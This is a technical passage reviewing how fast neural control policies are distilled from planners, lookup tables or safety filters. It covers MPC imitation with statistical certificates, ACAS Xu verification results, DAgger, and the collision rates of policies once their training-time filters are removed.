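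LeCun's planner falls outside this favorable class because its world model is a deep network and its costs can take almost any form. Even a robot with linear dynamics falls outside the class if it has to avoid a post. A region defined by linear inequalities contains the midpoint of any two of its points, but the midpoint between safe positions to the left and right of the post can lie inside the post.

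## Certificates and tests for a finished policy

Distillation doesn't transfer the planner's guarantee, but engineers can establish a new one for the student. They can design the planner to tolerate the student's errors and then test that the errors stay within that tolerance, or they can analyze the finished network mathematically. Both approaches have worked on small systems.

### Designing the planner for an imperfect student

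Under the margin condition, the teacher must leave room for the student's errors. To do this, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, first choose a bound $\eta$ on the student's action error. Within this bound, the student's action equals the planner's action plus a disturbance of at most $\eta$, so they design an MPC planner that keeps the system safe under every such disturbance.

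To do this, they tighten the planner's constraints. Suppose each state constraint has the form $h\cdot x\le 1$. At step $k$ of its prediction, the planner must instead satisfy $h\cdot x\le 1-\epsilon_k$, where

$$\epsilon_k=\epsilon\,\big(1+\sqrt{\rho}+\dots+\sqrt{\rho}^{\,k-1}\big)$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\eta$. The factor $\sqrt\rho$ describes how much a suitable feedback controller shrinks the gap between two neighboring trajectories in one step. The sum has the same form as the drift bound for a copied policy, with $\sqrt\rho$ in place of $a$. The method requires $\rho$ to be below 1 so that old errors fade. To cover what happens beyond the planning horizon, the plan must also end in a terminal set, a region around the target where a simple, known controller keeps the system safe indefinitely.

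Hertneck and colleagues prove that if the student's error never exceeds $\eta$, the closed loop satisfies its constraints at all times. No training method guarantees this error bound in advance, so they test for it. They draw $p$ independent starting states, run the student from each, and solve the planner's problem at every state along the way. A trajectory passes if the error stays within $\eta$ until the terminal set, where the simple controller can take over. Because the states come from the student's own runs, the test accounts for distribution shift, which the training loss does not measure.

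Let $\tilde\mu$ be the fraction of trajectories that pass and $\mu$ the true probability of passing. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, gives

$$\mu\;\ge\;\tilde\mu-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p}}$$

with confidence at least $1-\delta$. Here $\delta$ limits the chance that an unlucky draw of test trajectories makes a bad student look good.

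Their example is a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables and one control, the coolant flow, which ranges from 0 to 2. They set $\eta$ to 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of that range. Even with this small tolerance, the tightening under their constants grows to about 27% by the end of the 180-step plan, so the last predicted states must stay within roughly three quarters of the allowed range.

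Hertneck and colleagues solved the planner's problem at 1.6 million states and trained a network with about 100 hidden units. Of 34,980 test trajectories, 99.87% passed. With $\delta=0.01$, the formula subtracts 0.87 percentage points, which leaves 99%. This gives 99% confidence that the student is stable and satisfies its constraints from at least 99% of starting states. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC. The planner takes 0.71 seconds per action on average, which is too slow for a reactor with a control step of 0.1 seconds. The network takes 3 ms.

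About 45 trajectories failed the test because their error exceeded $\eta$ at some point. They didn't necessarily break a constraint, since the safety margin may still have absorbed the error. The choice of robust design also matters, because an earlier method would have allowed an action error of at most $10^{-41}$ in the same reactor, which no trained network could achieve.

Gonzalez Arango and colleagues point out that most methods for copying MPC have been demonstrated only in simulation. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (Nubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) is an exception, applying the approach to a real robot arm. It divides the planner's tolerance into one part for imitation error and another for model error. In thousands of runs with the robust planner itself, the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle.

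The student was harder to certify. Its action depends on 11 numbers, eight for the arm's state and three for the target position. Nubert and colleagues simplified its task by keeping only the constraint that the arm must not hit itself. They trained a network with about 5 million weights on about 50 million examples, but its error stayed within the tolerance at only about 90% of the sampled points. A trajectory passes only if all of its points do. If the points were independent, a run of 50 steps, or two seconds, would pass 0.5% of the time. Errors probably cluster, so the real rate should be higher, but Nubert and colleagues acknowledge that 90% is not enough for a high-probability guarantee on whole trajectories.

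The robot ran without the certificate, but the paper reports no failures in its experiments. The student sometimes exceeded the arm's acceleration limits, which the paper attributes mainly to sensor noise and an aggressive feedback term. The student responds within 40 ms, compared with 400 to 800 ms for the planner.

### How many test runs a guarantee takes

Hoeffding's inequality is convenient, but it requires more test runs than necessary when failures are rare. A student that fails with probability $q$ per run completes $n$ independent runs without failing with probability $(1-q)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $q$ or more with 99% confidence, testers need $n$ runs without a failure, where $n$ is large enough that $(1-q)^n \le 0.01$. This is the exact binomial bound for a test with no failures. The table compares it with Hoeffding's formula.

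| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, Hoeffding | Runs needed, exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 26,500 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 million | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 265 million | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 2.6 trillion | 4.6 million |

Hoeffding's formula has to work for any success rate, including 50%, where samples vary the most, so the number of runs it requires grows with $1/q^2$. The number required by the exact bound grows with $1/q$. With the data from Hertneck and colleagues, about 45 failures in 34,980 trajectories, the exact bound certifies a success rate of about 99.8% instead of 99%.

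Even with the exact bound, testing for rare failures takes a long time, especially if the test has to call the planner at every step. Checking one pick-and-place run with V-JEPA 2's planner would take nearly five minutes. At that speed, 459 runs take about 37 hours on one graphics card, and 4.6 million runs take 42 years. Testers can avoid calling the planner by running the student alone and counting constraint violations. The student then doesn't have to match the planner closely, but the result covers only the length of the test run, whereas Hertneck and colleagues' argument extends to all later times.

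Training and testing another student each time one fails validation weakens the statistical guarantee. Each test has up to a 1% chance of approving a student that doesn't meet the standard, so over ten attempts the chance of approving such a student could be as high as 10%. Testers can correct for this by using a smaller $\delta$ for each attempt.

The guarantee also holds only for the distribution of starting states that the testers sampled. Hertneck and colleagues sampled uniformly from all states where the planner can find a solution. Suppose the policy fails from every state in a corner that makes up 1% of those states, and from nowhere else. If the real reactor starts in that corner half the time, it will fail half the time, and the certificate will still be correct. More generally, if no starting state is more than $k$ times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate can rise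 by at most a factor of $k$, but this limit doesn't apply when an adversary can choose the starting state.

The sampled distribution also includes the simulator. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, tested very small networks for a quadrotor drone, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units each. They trained these policies directly, without a planner to copy, because compressing a policy after certification, including by distillation, invalidates its guarantee. They required a failure rate of at most 1%, with 99% confidence, under random sensor and motor noise.

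One design added a learned correction to a conventional controller. In simulation, it met the standard at all five network sizes and both control rates, but the versions that Cao and colleagues flew on a real drone crashed at both rates. They attribute the crashes to the difference between the real drone and the simplified model behind the conventional controller. A policy without that controller completed the course. The statistics for both designs were sound, but they applied only to the simulated drone.

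### The ACAS Xu networks

The most thoroughly studied compressed safety policy is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it chooses one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Its designers computed the policy offline by dynamic programming, a method that works out the long-run value of each action in each state. The objective balances the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The computation therefore does in advance, for every state, what a planner with a guardrail cost does for one state at a time.

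The result is a table of scores covering 120 million combinations of distance, angles, speeds, time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory. Even after the designers shrank the table by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce the scores.

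When trained with ordinary squared error, the network matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the best and second-best advisories often have similar scores and a small error can change which one is best. Julian and colleagues switched to a loss that penalizes errors more heavily if they could change the best advisory, which raised the match to 90–94%. The network and table disagreed in 2.02% of all the table's states.

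In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had a lower rate of near mid-air collisions than the table it was trained to imitate, at 1.27 per 10,000 encounters against 1.55. Julian and colleagues attribute this to interpolation, since the table uses the nearest stored state while the network's output varies smoothly between states. But the network was 50 times slower, so they replaced it with 45 small ones. The first set was less safe than an updated version of the table, at 1.85 per 10,000 against 1.47. Further changes to the training brought the rate down to 1.45.

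Distillation can make a policy harder to adjust, as one of those changes shows. Designers tune the table by adding costs to its scores at run time, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early. These costs affected the networks much less, because the new loss had widened the gap between the best advisory's score and the others. Julian and colleagues had to retrain the networks with the costs included.

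Simulations can't cover every state, so researchers tried to prove properties of the networks. Katz and colleagues (2017) built a solver called Reluplex to do this. Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, and once every unit's setting is known, the network is a set of linear equations. The 300 units of one ACAS Xu network have $2^{300}$ possible combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property and tries both settings of a unit only when it has to. In practice, fixing about 10% of the units often settled the rest. If it shows that no violating input exists, the property holds for every input in the specified range, barring rounding errors in the solver.

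The researchers tested ten properties. For example, the 42 networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead. Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated option when a slower aircraft is far away. It failed in 35 networks, but the researchers judged this acceptable. For one network, the solver found an input where the advisory was inconsistent with the table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The search took about 11 hours, and some others timed out.

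Each of these properties concerns a single advisory, so a network can satisfy all of them and still cause a collision through a series of advisories. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that guaranteeing safety requires the analysis to include how the aircraft moves.

Bak and Tran (2022) did this for the full range of speeds and angles in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from every possible collision and worked backward one second at a time. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid and ran the networks on each grid point. If a path led back to a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, they replayed it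 with the original networks and unrounded inputs.

They expected to prove safety, but usually found a collision within a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft starts turning as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but it can't get away in time. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into that path. A programming detail may cause the third collision. Seconds before it, the angle to the intruder jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, and the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The two angles represent the same direction but are very different inputs.

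The aircraft was proved safe when its own speed was limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to the networks with rounded inputs, which behave like a large lookup table again. A real aircraft would have to round its inputs too for the proof to hold.

Earlier simulations didn't settle the matter because the collisions are rare. Bak and Tran ran random encounters under the same assumptions and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters when the aircraft started at equal altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the rate was 0.07 per 1.5 million, or about one in 21 million. Testers who ran 4.6 million encounters at different starting altitudes would see no collision about 80% of the time. They could then correctly certify a failure rate below one in a million, even though collisions would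 still be possible.

The evidence doesn't establish that compression caused these collisions. Bak and Tran analyzed the networks but don't report replaying the same encounters with the original table. The slow aircraft that turned too late might have had the same problem under the table, since the system doesn't act beyond its range. The networks were also an early prototype. But the case shows that a compressed policy can outperform its teacher in simulation and pass many formal checks, yet still steer an aircraft into a collision.

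*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) later found similar problems in networks that issue climb and descend advisories. It analyzed the networks over unlimited time and found several advisories unsafe, including commands to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. In another test case, the researchers discovered only through verification that a controller that performed very well on average was vulnerable to unlikely gusts of wind.

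### What verification tools can handle

Most current tools work forward instead of backward. They start with a set of possible states, compute a set certain to contain every action the network could choose in those states, and use it to compute a set containing every possible next state. They repeat this at each step. If none of the sets of states touches an unsafe region, the policy is safe for the period covered. But each step adds states the system can't actually reach, and after many steps the sets can become too large to prove anything, even if the policy is safe.

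Developers compare their tools in a yearly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents this year's results for four tools on 12 benchmark problems. The largest networks had at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Tools that examine a network alone can handle larger networks, but repeated interaction with the environment makes the problem much harder. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), although one tool was considerably faster.

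Several of the benchmark policies are distilled. For a simple model of a car, engineers trained a network with 500 hidden units to copy an MPC planner. Three tools proved in about 7 to 11 seconds that the network drives the car to its goal. The proof covers only ten seconds of driving from a starting square 0.05 units wide, with almost no variation in initial heading or speed. All three tools that tried the airplane problem found that its controller, which was trained by imitation, violated its safety requirement. A spacecraft docking problem with only four state variables remains unsolved because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance.

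The way a network is trained can make it easier to verify. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, Sasaki and colleagues compare a standard network with one trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. One tool took nearly seven minutes to verify the standard network and just over two seconds to verify the other. A team that needs a certificate can therefore plan for verification when distilling the policy. Size remains a barrier. The first hidden layer of Nubert and colleagues' robot-arm network has 1,024 neurons, more than any entire network in the competition.

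### The teacher as a reference

A distilled policy has an advantage over an ordinary end-to-end network, such as one trained on recordings of human drivers, because its teacher still exists. An auditor can run the teacher at any state to find the right action. The recordings contain the drivers' actions only in situations they encountered.

The methods above depend heavily on being able to compare the student with its teacher, whether that is a planner or a table. Hertneck and colleagues compared the student with the planner at every step of a test run. Julian and colleagues checked their network against all 120 million states in the table. When Reluplex found an inconsistent advisory, the table showed that it was a mistake and could supply the correct scores for retraining. An auditor can also search for the states where student and teacher disagree most, instead of waiting for random tests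 to find them.

Some disagreements are harmless. If a car can pass a post safely on either side, a student that goes right when the planner goes left may be just as safe, despite its large action error. The ACAS Xu network disagreed with its table in 2% of states but had fewer collisions in simulation. So it helps to also use the teacher to measure how bad the student's choice is. The ACAS Xu table has a score for every advisory, so an auditor can look up the difference. With a planner, the auditor can fix the student's action as the first step, let the planner optimize the rest, and compare the result's objective value with that of the planner's own plan. The disagreement is serious if the planner finds no safe continuation.

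The planner that serves as the teacher is only as reliable as its cost function and world model, and a student that copies its mistakes passes the audit. The planner may also find no solution in states it would never have entered itself, which may be where an auditor most wants an answer. Running the planner is slow, but an audit can take days on many computers before deployment. Simpler checks that run while the machine acts, such as safety filters, have to keep up with the machine.

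### Images and learned representations

All the proofs above concern policies with a few meaningful inputs, such as distance and speed. An auditor can easily define "every state where the intruder is within 500 feet", but no one has a comparable formula for every camera image that shows a pedestrian within five metres. A proof about all combinations of pixels would be needlessly difficult, because most of them are not realistic images. A proof about small changes to a few photographs would not cover most situations on the road.

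A closed-loop proof also requires predicting the policy's next input. For ACAS Xu, basic geometry gives the next distance and angle, but a camera-based policy requires a model of how the whole scene will look after the car moves. If that model is learned, the proof holds only as far as the model is accurate.

Even without images, a policy can have too many inputs to check on a grid. Hertneck and colleagues used a grid with 1,600 points per side for their reactor's two-dimensional state space. A grid with as many points per side would need about $10^{35}$ points for the 11 inputs of Nubert and colleagues' robot arm. A small grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs.

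Statistical testing avoids this problem, because 459 successful runs support the same conclusion whether the policy has two inputs or a million. But the runs have to be independent samples of the conditions the machine will face, and someone has to determine whether each one was safe. This is easy in a simulator, though the images may look different from real ones. Tests on real roads use real images, but it would be hard to collect millions of independent runs, and failures could hurt people.

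Learned representations also make the teacher a less reliable reference. In LeCun's design, the planner (the teacher) and the compiled policy (the student) both work from the perception module's estimate of the state. If that module misses a pedestrian, both may drive on, and the audit will find that they agree. A teacher with access to the simulator's true state would have the pedestrian in its input. But if the student's input is the same with and without the pedestrian, no amount of training can make the student respond correctly in both cases.

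## Control experiments: policies copied from planners or trained under safety filters

To build a fast policy that is meant to inherit safety, engineers usually either train a network to copy the actions of a planner or another teacher, or train it by reinforcement learning while a safety filter corrects its actions, and then remove the filter. Each method has produced some policies that fail in more than half of their runs and others that finish a thousand or more runs without a collision. Training details account for much of the difference.

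### A student that cuts through the obstacle

The obstacle test by Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa is simple enough to trace a failure back to its cause. A point moves on a plane, and each action is its displacement in the next step. It has 100 steps to reach a target, and a circle with a radius of 1.5 blocks the direct path. The safety measure is

$$h(x)=\|x\|^2-1.5^2$$

where $x$ is the position relative to the circle's center. It is positive outside the circle and negative inside.

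They compared three fast policies in 500 scenarios held out from training. The first, the teacher, was a small neural network trained by simulating whole runs and adjusting the network to reduce a total cost, which included a penalty for entering the circle. It never entered the circle. The second was a formula with twelve terms, trained on the same cost in the same way. It entered the circle in one scenario (0.2%), by a tiny amount. The third, the distilled student, used the same twelve terms, but with coefficients from a least-squares fit to the teacher's actions. It entered the circle in 60.8% of the scenarios. At worst, $h$ fell to $-1.61$, which puts the point 0.8 from the center, about halfway from the edge to the center.

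The student's action error was at most 0.08 in the states the teacher visited, where the training data lie, but it reached 0.35 in the states the student visited. In this environment an action error moves the next state by the same amount, and outside the circle $h$ changes at least three times as fast as distance. Proving the student safe by the margin condition would therefore require a teacher margin of at least $3\times0.35=1.05$, even if the drift lasted only one step. The teacher's margin was 0.06, which corresponds to a clearance of 0.02, while the proof requires about 0.32. Even an error of 0.08 would have required four times the teacher's margin.

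The 60.8% figure is weak evidence of how often distilled policies fail in general. The student was a formula with twelve terms, which cannot match the teacher everywhere, and a larger network would have copied the teacher more closely. The student also got no DAgger rounds, and the teacher was not a slow planner but a network that needs only 28 microseconds per action. The comparison does isolate the effect of the training objective. A twelve-term formula can avoid the circle almost every time, but fitting the terms to the teacher's actions produced a different policy.

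The distilled student broke no constraints in two other tasks, controlling the levels in a pair of water tanks and calming an oscillator whose limits lie far outside its usual cycle. It was a poor copy in these tasks too, and its tracking error in the tanks was about 17 times that of the formula trained on the cost. But the constraints weren't tight, so the errors reduced performance instead of safety.

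### Copying a real planner

Samuel and Verma (2026), in *Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators*, distilled an actual MPC planner. Their simulated robot arm alternates motorized joints with bellows that extend under air pressure. The planner has a hard constraint that stops neighboring bellows from touching, with a margin of 0.10 radians. It can't finish a plan within the arm's 5 ms control step, but the distilled policy can because it is 68 to 170 times faster. A run succeeds if the tip of the arm stays within 10 mm of its goal for 20 steps in a row.

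With two arm segments, the planner never collided. Samuel and Verma trained the first student on 331,000 recorded steps, all from runs in which the planner succeeded. On planner states held out from training, the student's typical action error was 0.09 on a scale from $-1$ to 1. When the student controlled the arm, it collided in 16% of runs. Samuel and Verma attribute this to the recordings, which contain no states near a collision.

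DAgger fixed the problem by labeling every state the student visited, including states on the way into a collision. The collision rate fell to 0.6% after one round, and after two rounds there were no collisions in 1,000 runs. The success rate rose from 55.4% to 93.7%. On identical goals, the student came within three percentage points of the planner.

The three-segment arm was harder. Plain copying produced a student that collided in 44.1% of runs, compared with 0.9% for the planner. Another difficulty was that the planner works toward a target posture, while the student receives only the target position of the arm's tip, which many postures can reach. The recordings could therefore contain different actions for the same student input. This is the same conflict as between passing a post on the left and on the right, except that here it comes from a missing input. Samuel and Verma removed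 it with a rule that assigns one posture to each target position.

Average imitation error was a poor guide to the student's behavior. A wider network raised the success rate from about 64% to 78.8%, but the average error on validation data barely changed, from 0.0602 to 0.0596. The planner's pressure commands are often at one extreme or the other, so a few badly timed switches can make a run fail without changing the average much. Samuel and Verma also used validation error to choose which version of a network to keep, and once kept a version that succeeded in only 27.7% of runs. After that, they chose versions by running them on the arm.

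Their final three-segment student succeeded in 94.2% of runs on a wider set of goals. It had no collisions in 1,000 runs on the full task or in another 1,000 on the harder half. With a 100-gram payload on the tip, however, the student succeeded in 42.4% of runs, while the planner still succeeded in all of them. When the arm was 40% heavier than the planner's model assumed, the student collided twice. These students copied the planner's reactions in the conditions they trained on, and those reactions were less reliable when the arm changed.

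### A safety teacher that erases the skill

Distillation can also fail by destroying the student's ability to do its task. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, start with diffusion policies for two-armed robots. The policies can already pour water or stack blocks, but they often poke objects or knock them over. The teacher in this case is not a planner. It is the original policy with its actions shifted away from safety costs. If the original policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(a\mid s)$, the teacher's probabilities are

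$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_k\lambda_k\,c_k(s,a)\Big)$$

where $c_k$ is a safety cost and $\lambda_k$ its weight. A weighted cost of 3 makes an action about 20 times less likely relative to an action with no cost. It doesn't rule the action out, so the teacher's guardrails are prices, like those in LeCun's planner. To calculate the costs, the teacher needs to know exactly where the objects are. A deployed robot may lack this information, so Wu and colleagues distill the teacher into a policy that never calculates them.

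Distilling the full-strength teacher in one go reduced the student's task success to near zero on both plotted tasks. The student collects its own training data by acting, so a sudden change in its behavior takes it into unfamiliar states. In those states, the safety costs push it away from hazards, but no task reward guides it back to the task. This loss of skill isn't evidence that the student became more dangerous, because a robot that never reaches the bottle can't knock it over.

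Wu and colleagues avoided the collapse by raising the costs gradually. In each round, the teacher is the previous student plus a small fraction of the total safety cost. They prove that if training finds the best policy in each round, the average safety cost never rises. The policy's change in each round, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ), is also at most the added fraction times the range of the weighted costs. With this schedule, a standard diffusion policy's average task success across seven simulated tasks rose from 45% to 73%. The share of runs without a safety violation rose from 41% to 65%, but about a third still had one. Wu and colleagues describe the method as risk reduction, not a formal guarantee.

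### Training behind a filter that later disappears

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, and on a real robot some of the errors are crashes. A safety filter lets the training go ahead without them. A typical filter uses a barrier function $h$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and requires the robot's velocity $v$ to satisfy

$$\nabla h\cdot v\;\ge\;-\alpha h$$

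The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, so the robot may approach an obstacle no faster than a speed proportional to the remaining distance. If the policy proposes a velocity that breaks this condition, the filter makes the smallest change to the velocity that satisfies it.

Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from a wall and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. The filter lets it approach at no more than 1 m/s. Whether the policy proposes 3 m/s or 10 m/s, the robot moves at 1 m/s and earns the same reward, so nothing in the training data makes 10 m/s look worse than 1 m/s. Without the filter, a robot that proposes 3 m/s hits the wall in about 0.17 seconds.

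In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) call this problem by its existing name, action aliasing. It is particularly harmful in actor-critic methods, which train one network, the critic, to estimate each action's long-run reward, and another, the actor, to choose actions with high estimates. The critic credits an unsafe proposal with the good result of the filter's correction, so the actor is not trained to avoid it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) had already warned in *Safety Filtering While Training* that a policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it. They kept the filter on after training.

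*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of the effect for a simulated robot that must reach a goal among obstacles. It tested each policy in 1,000 random environments.

| Training method | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | not applicable | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not applicable | 91.9% |
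| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only a filter did worse without that filter than a policy trained with no safety measures, because ordinary training lets the robot crash and lose reward for it.

The safety reward restores the missing signal by penalizing the proposal itself. With $v_{\text{safe}}$ for the filter's corrected velocity and a constant $\sigma$ that sets the scale, it is

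$$r=\min\big(\nabla h\cdot v+\alpha h,\;0\big)+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|v-v_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)-1$$

The first term is zero if the proposal satisfies the filter's condition, and otherwise it is minus the excess speed. The remaining part is zero if the filter changes nothing and approaches $-1$ as the correction grows. For the robot near the wall, with $\sigma=0.5$ m/s, proposing 1.5 m/s now gives a reward of about $-1.1$ and proposing 3 m/s about $-3$, although both proposals still produce the same motion.

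Most of the benefit came from this reward. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference of eight runs in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The filter helped more when the robot's motion was noisy, raising the rate from 87.6% to 91.7%, and it also prevents crashes during training. But even the policy trained with both the reward and the filter failed in 73 of 1,000 environments when it ran without the filter, compared with 10 when the filter stayed on.

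Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both measures. Without a filter, it steered around obstacles that its operator had told it to walk into, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high. Yang and colleagues give no failure rates for these demonstrations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend a similar penalty on the size of each correction, but note that the penalty can't guarantee that the finished policy always proposes safe actions.

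### Labels for the states a filter prevents

Gadipudi and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, with several robots at once. They wanted to train with a central filter and then run each robot on its own policy and sensors. Disc-shaped robots start on a circle in a 10-metre square arena and have to reach the opposite side, so they all meet among the obstacles in the middle. During training, the filter corrects all their actions together, for which it needs every robot's position and proposed action. For 20 robots, the filter takes 16.9 ms per step, while each robot's own policy takes 0.6 ms.

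The first experiment used soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, with the safety filter on throughout training, and the robots never collided. With the filter off, three robots among four obstacles collided in 98.3% of episodes. All of the robots still reached their goals, so the policy would have received a perfect score on a test that measured only task success.

Action aliasing is one cause. The other is that a working filter keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain no examples of how to get out of one. The MPC recordings for the pneumatic arm had the same gap.

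To deal with aliasing, Gadipudi and colleagues switched to implicit Q-learning, which learns only from the actions the robots carried out after the filter's corrections and never has to estimate the value of an unsafe proposal. This change alone cut the collision rate from 98.3% to 8.0%. But when they put 16 robots in the arena instead of three, every episode had a collision.

The second change fills the gap in the data. At each training update, the program builds 256 arrangements of the robots. For 40% of them, it takes a recorded scene and places robots within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or another robot, heading toward it. Another 30% are recorded states, and the other 30% are recorded states with random disturbances. For each arrangement, a simple controller outputs an action toward the goal, the filter corrects it, and the policy trains to reproduce the corrected action.

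This step is distillation, with the filter and the simple controller together as the teacher. It labels states outside the teacher's own runs, as DAgger does, but unlike DAgger it never requires the half-trained student to act, so no robot has to come close to a crash to provide an example. With both changes, three robots among four obstacles had no collisions in 300 episodes.

### Why the errors need not accumulate

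The drift bound for a copied policy compares the student's trajectory with the teacher's, and the gap between them can grow exponentially. Gadipudi and colleagues instead follow the barrier function along the student's own trajectory. Let $u$ be the velocity the student chooses in state $x$, and let $\nu$ be the amount by which it breaks the filter's condition:

$$\nu(x)=\max\big(0,\;-\alpha h(x)-\nabla h(x)\cdot u\big)$$

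Here $h$ is the distance to an obstacle minus a constant. Distance is a convex function of position, so it always lies on or above its tangent. A step of duration $\Delta t$ therefore can't reduce $h$ by more than its current rate of change predicts, which gives

$$h(x_{t+1})\;\ge\;(1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h(x_t)-\Delta t\,\nu(x_t)$$

Each step multiplies any earlier shortfall by $1-\alpha\Delta t$ and adds at most $\Delta t\,\nu$. If the robot starts with $h\ge0$ and $\nu$ never exceeds $\bar\nu$, the accumulated shortfall is bounded by a geometric series that sums to at most $\bar\nu/\alpha$, so $h$ never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$, however long the run lasts.

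The filter's boundary lies a distance $\rho$ outside the point of contact, so a collision requires $h<-\rho$, which cannot happen if $\bar\nu<\alpha\rho$. In the experiments with direct velocity control, $\alpha$ was 3 per second and $\rho$ was 7.5 cm for obstacles. A robot could therefore exceed its permitted approach speed by almost 22.5 cm/s at every step without hitting an obstacle.

The growth factor disappears because the student no longer has to stay near the teacher's path. It can take a different route, as long as it nearly satisfies the filter's condition wherever it goes. This also helps when the student has less information than the teacher. A robot with only local sensors can't reproduce the central filter's action exactly, because that action depends on what its neighbor is about to do. But the condition for each pair of robots splits into two halves, and if each robot nearly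 satisfies its own half, the two can't collide, even when neither matches the teacher.

The imitation error limits $\nu$, but training measures that error only in the states that received labels. To get a collision probability, Gadipudi and colleagues therefore assume coverage: for some constant $C$, the student never visits any set of states more than $C$ times as often as training sampled it. The probability of hitting a particular obstacle at a given step is then at most

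$$\frac{C\;\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]$ is the average over the training states. If the student can reach a kind of situation that training never sampled, no value of $C$ works. The designer does choose the synthetic states, though, which makes coverage easier to achieve than with recordings.

With the values measured in an audit of the trained policies, this bound is too weak to certify even one episode. The typical (root-mean-square) violation for one policy was 0.05 m/s, and the measured $C$ for obstacles was at most 0.83, which gives a bound of about 4% on the collision probability at each step. Summed over steps, the bound passes 100% after about 25 steps, and an episode can last 1,000. The policy actually collided in 0.7% of episodes. The theorem still helps explain why the method works and which errors matter.

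The guarantee also applies only to robots that set their velocity directly. For robots that control their acceleration, as most real machines do, Gadipudi and colleagues prove a version with an extra error term. In one simulated approach, this kind of error reduced the robot's clearance by 8 to 10 cm, out of a 10 cm margin. They rely on tests for these robots. Both the 98.3% failure and the later flights with real drones involved acceleration control.

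### Zero collisions in 1,800 episodes

The main result is that policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, 300 in each of six settings. The settings had one or three robots, two or four obstacles, and either kind of control.

With no collisions in 1,800 episodes, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is about 0.17%, or one collision in every 600 episodes. An episode lasts at most 50 seconds, so at that rate a team in constant operation could have a collision about every eight hours. The total pools 18 separately trained policies with 100 episodes each, and for any one policy the upper bound is about 3%.

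Policies that could see the whole arena did worse. With three robots and four obstacles, they collided in 7.3% of episodes under velocity control and 8.3% under acceleration control. Every collision was between a robot and an obstacle, typically because the robot cut too close in a narrow gap. The policies with local sensing waited instead, and a few more of their robots failed to reach their goals in time.

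Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the network and the form of its inputs are a more likely explanation for the local policies' better safety. The whole-arena policies were plain networks that received positions. The local policies used a different kind of network, which received the barrier value and direction for each nearby object, the same information the filter uses. This second kind of network also had no collisions in 300 episodes when its sensing range was unlimited.

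Training with a few robots doesn't cover dense crowds, so the policies became less safe in large teams. Policies trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but with 20 robots and random starting points, 3.3% of episodes had a collision. In the audit, a policy with velocity control typically broke the filter's condition by 0.05 m/s in its training scenes and by 0.17 m/s in a team of 16. Its collision rate rose from 0.7% to 16.3%.

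The team also flew the policies on groups of three and five small quadrotors without a filter, and 17 of 18 flights had no contact. In the other flight, the policy's commands brought two drones together in a narrow opening, and they touched. The policy's input gave each physical obstacle a radius of 30 cm instead of its real 16 cm. In four of the flights, a drone entered this enlarged outline, but no propeller came within 3 cm of an obstacle's real edge. The lack of contact is therefore partly due to a margin that the designers added by hand.

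### The training choices that matter

Gadipudi and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, which helps separate the possible explanations. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision, for policies trained with three robots under acceleration control.

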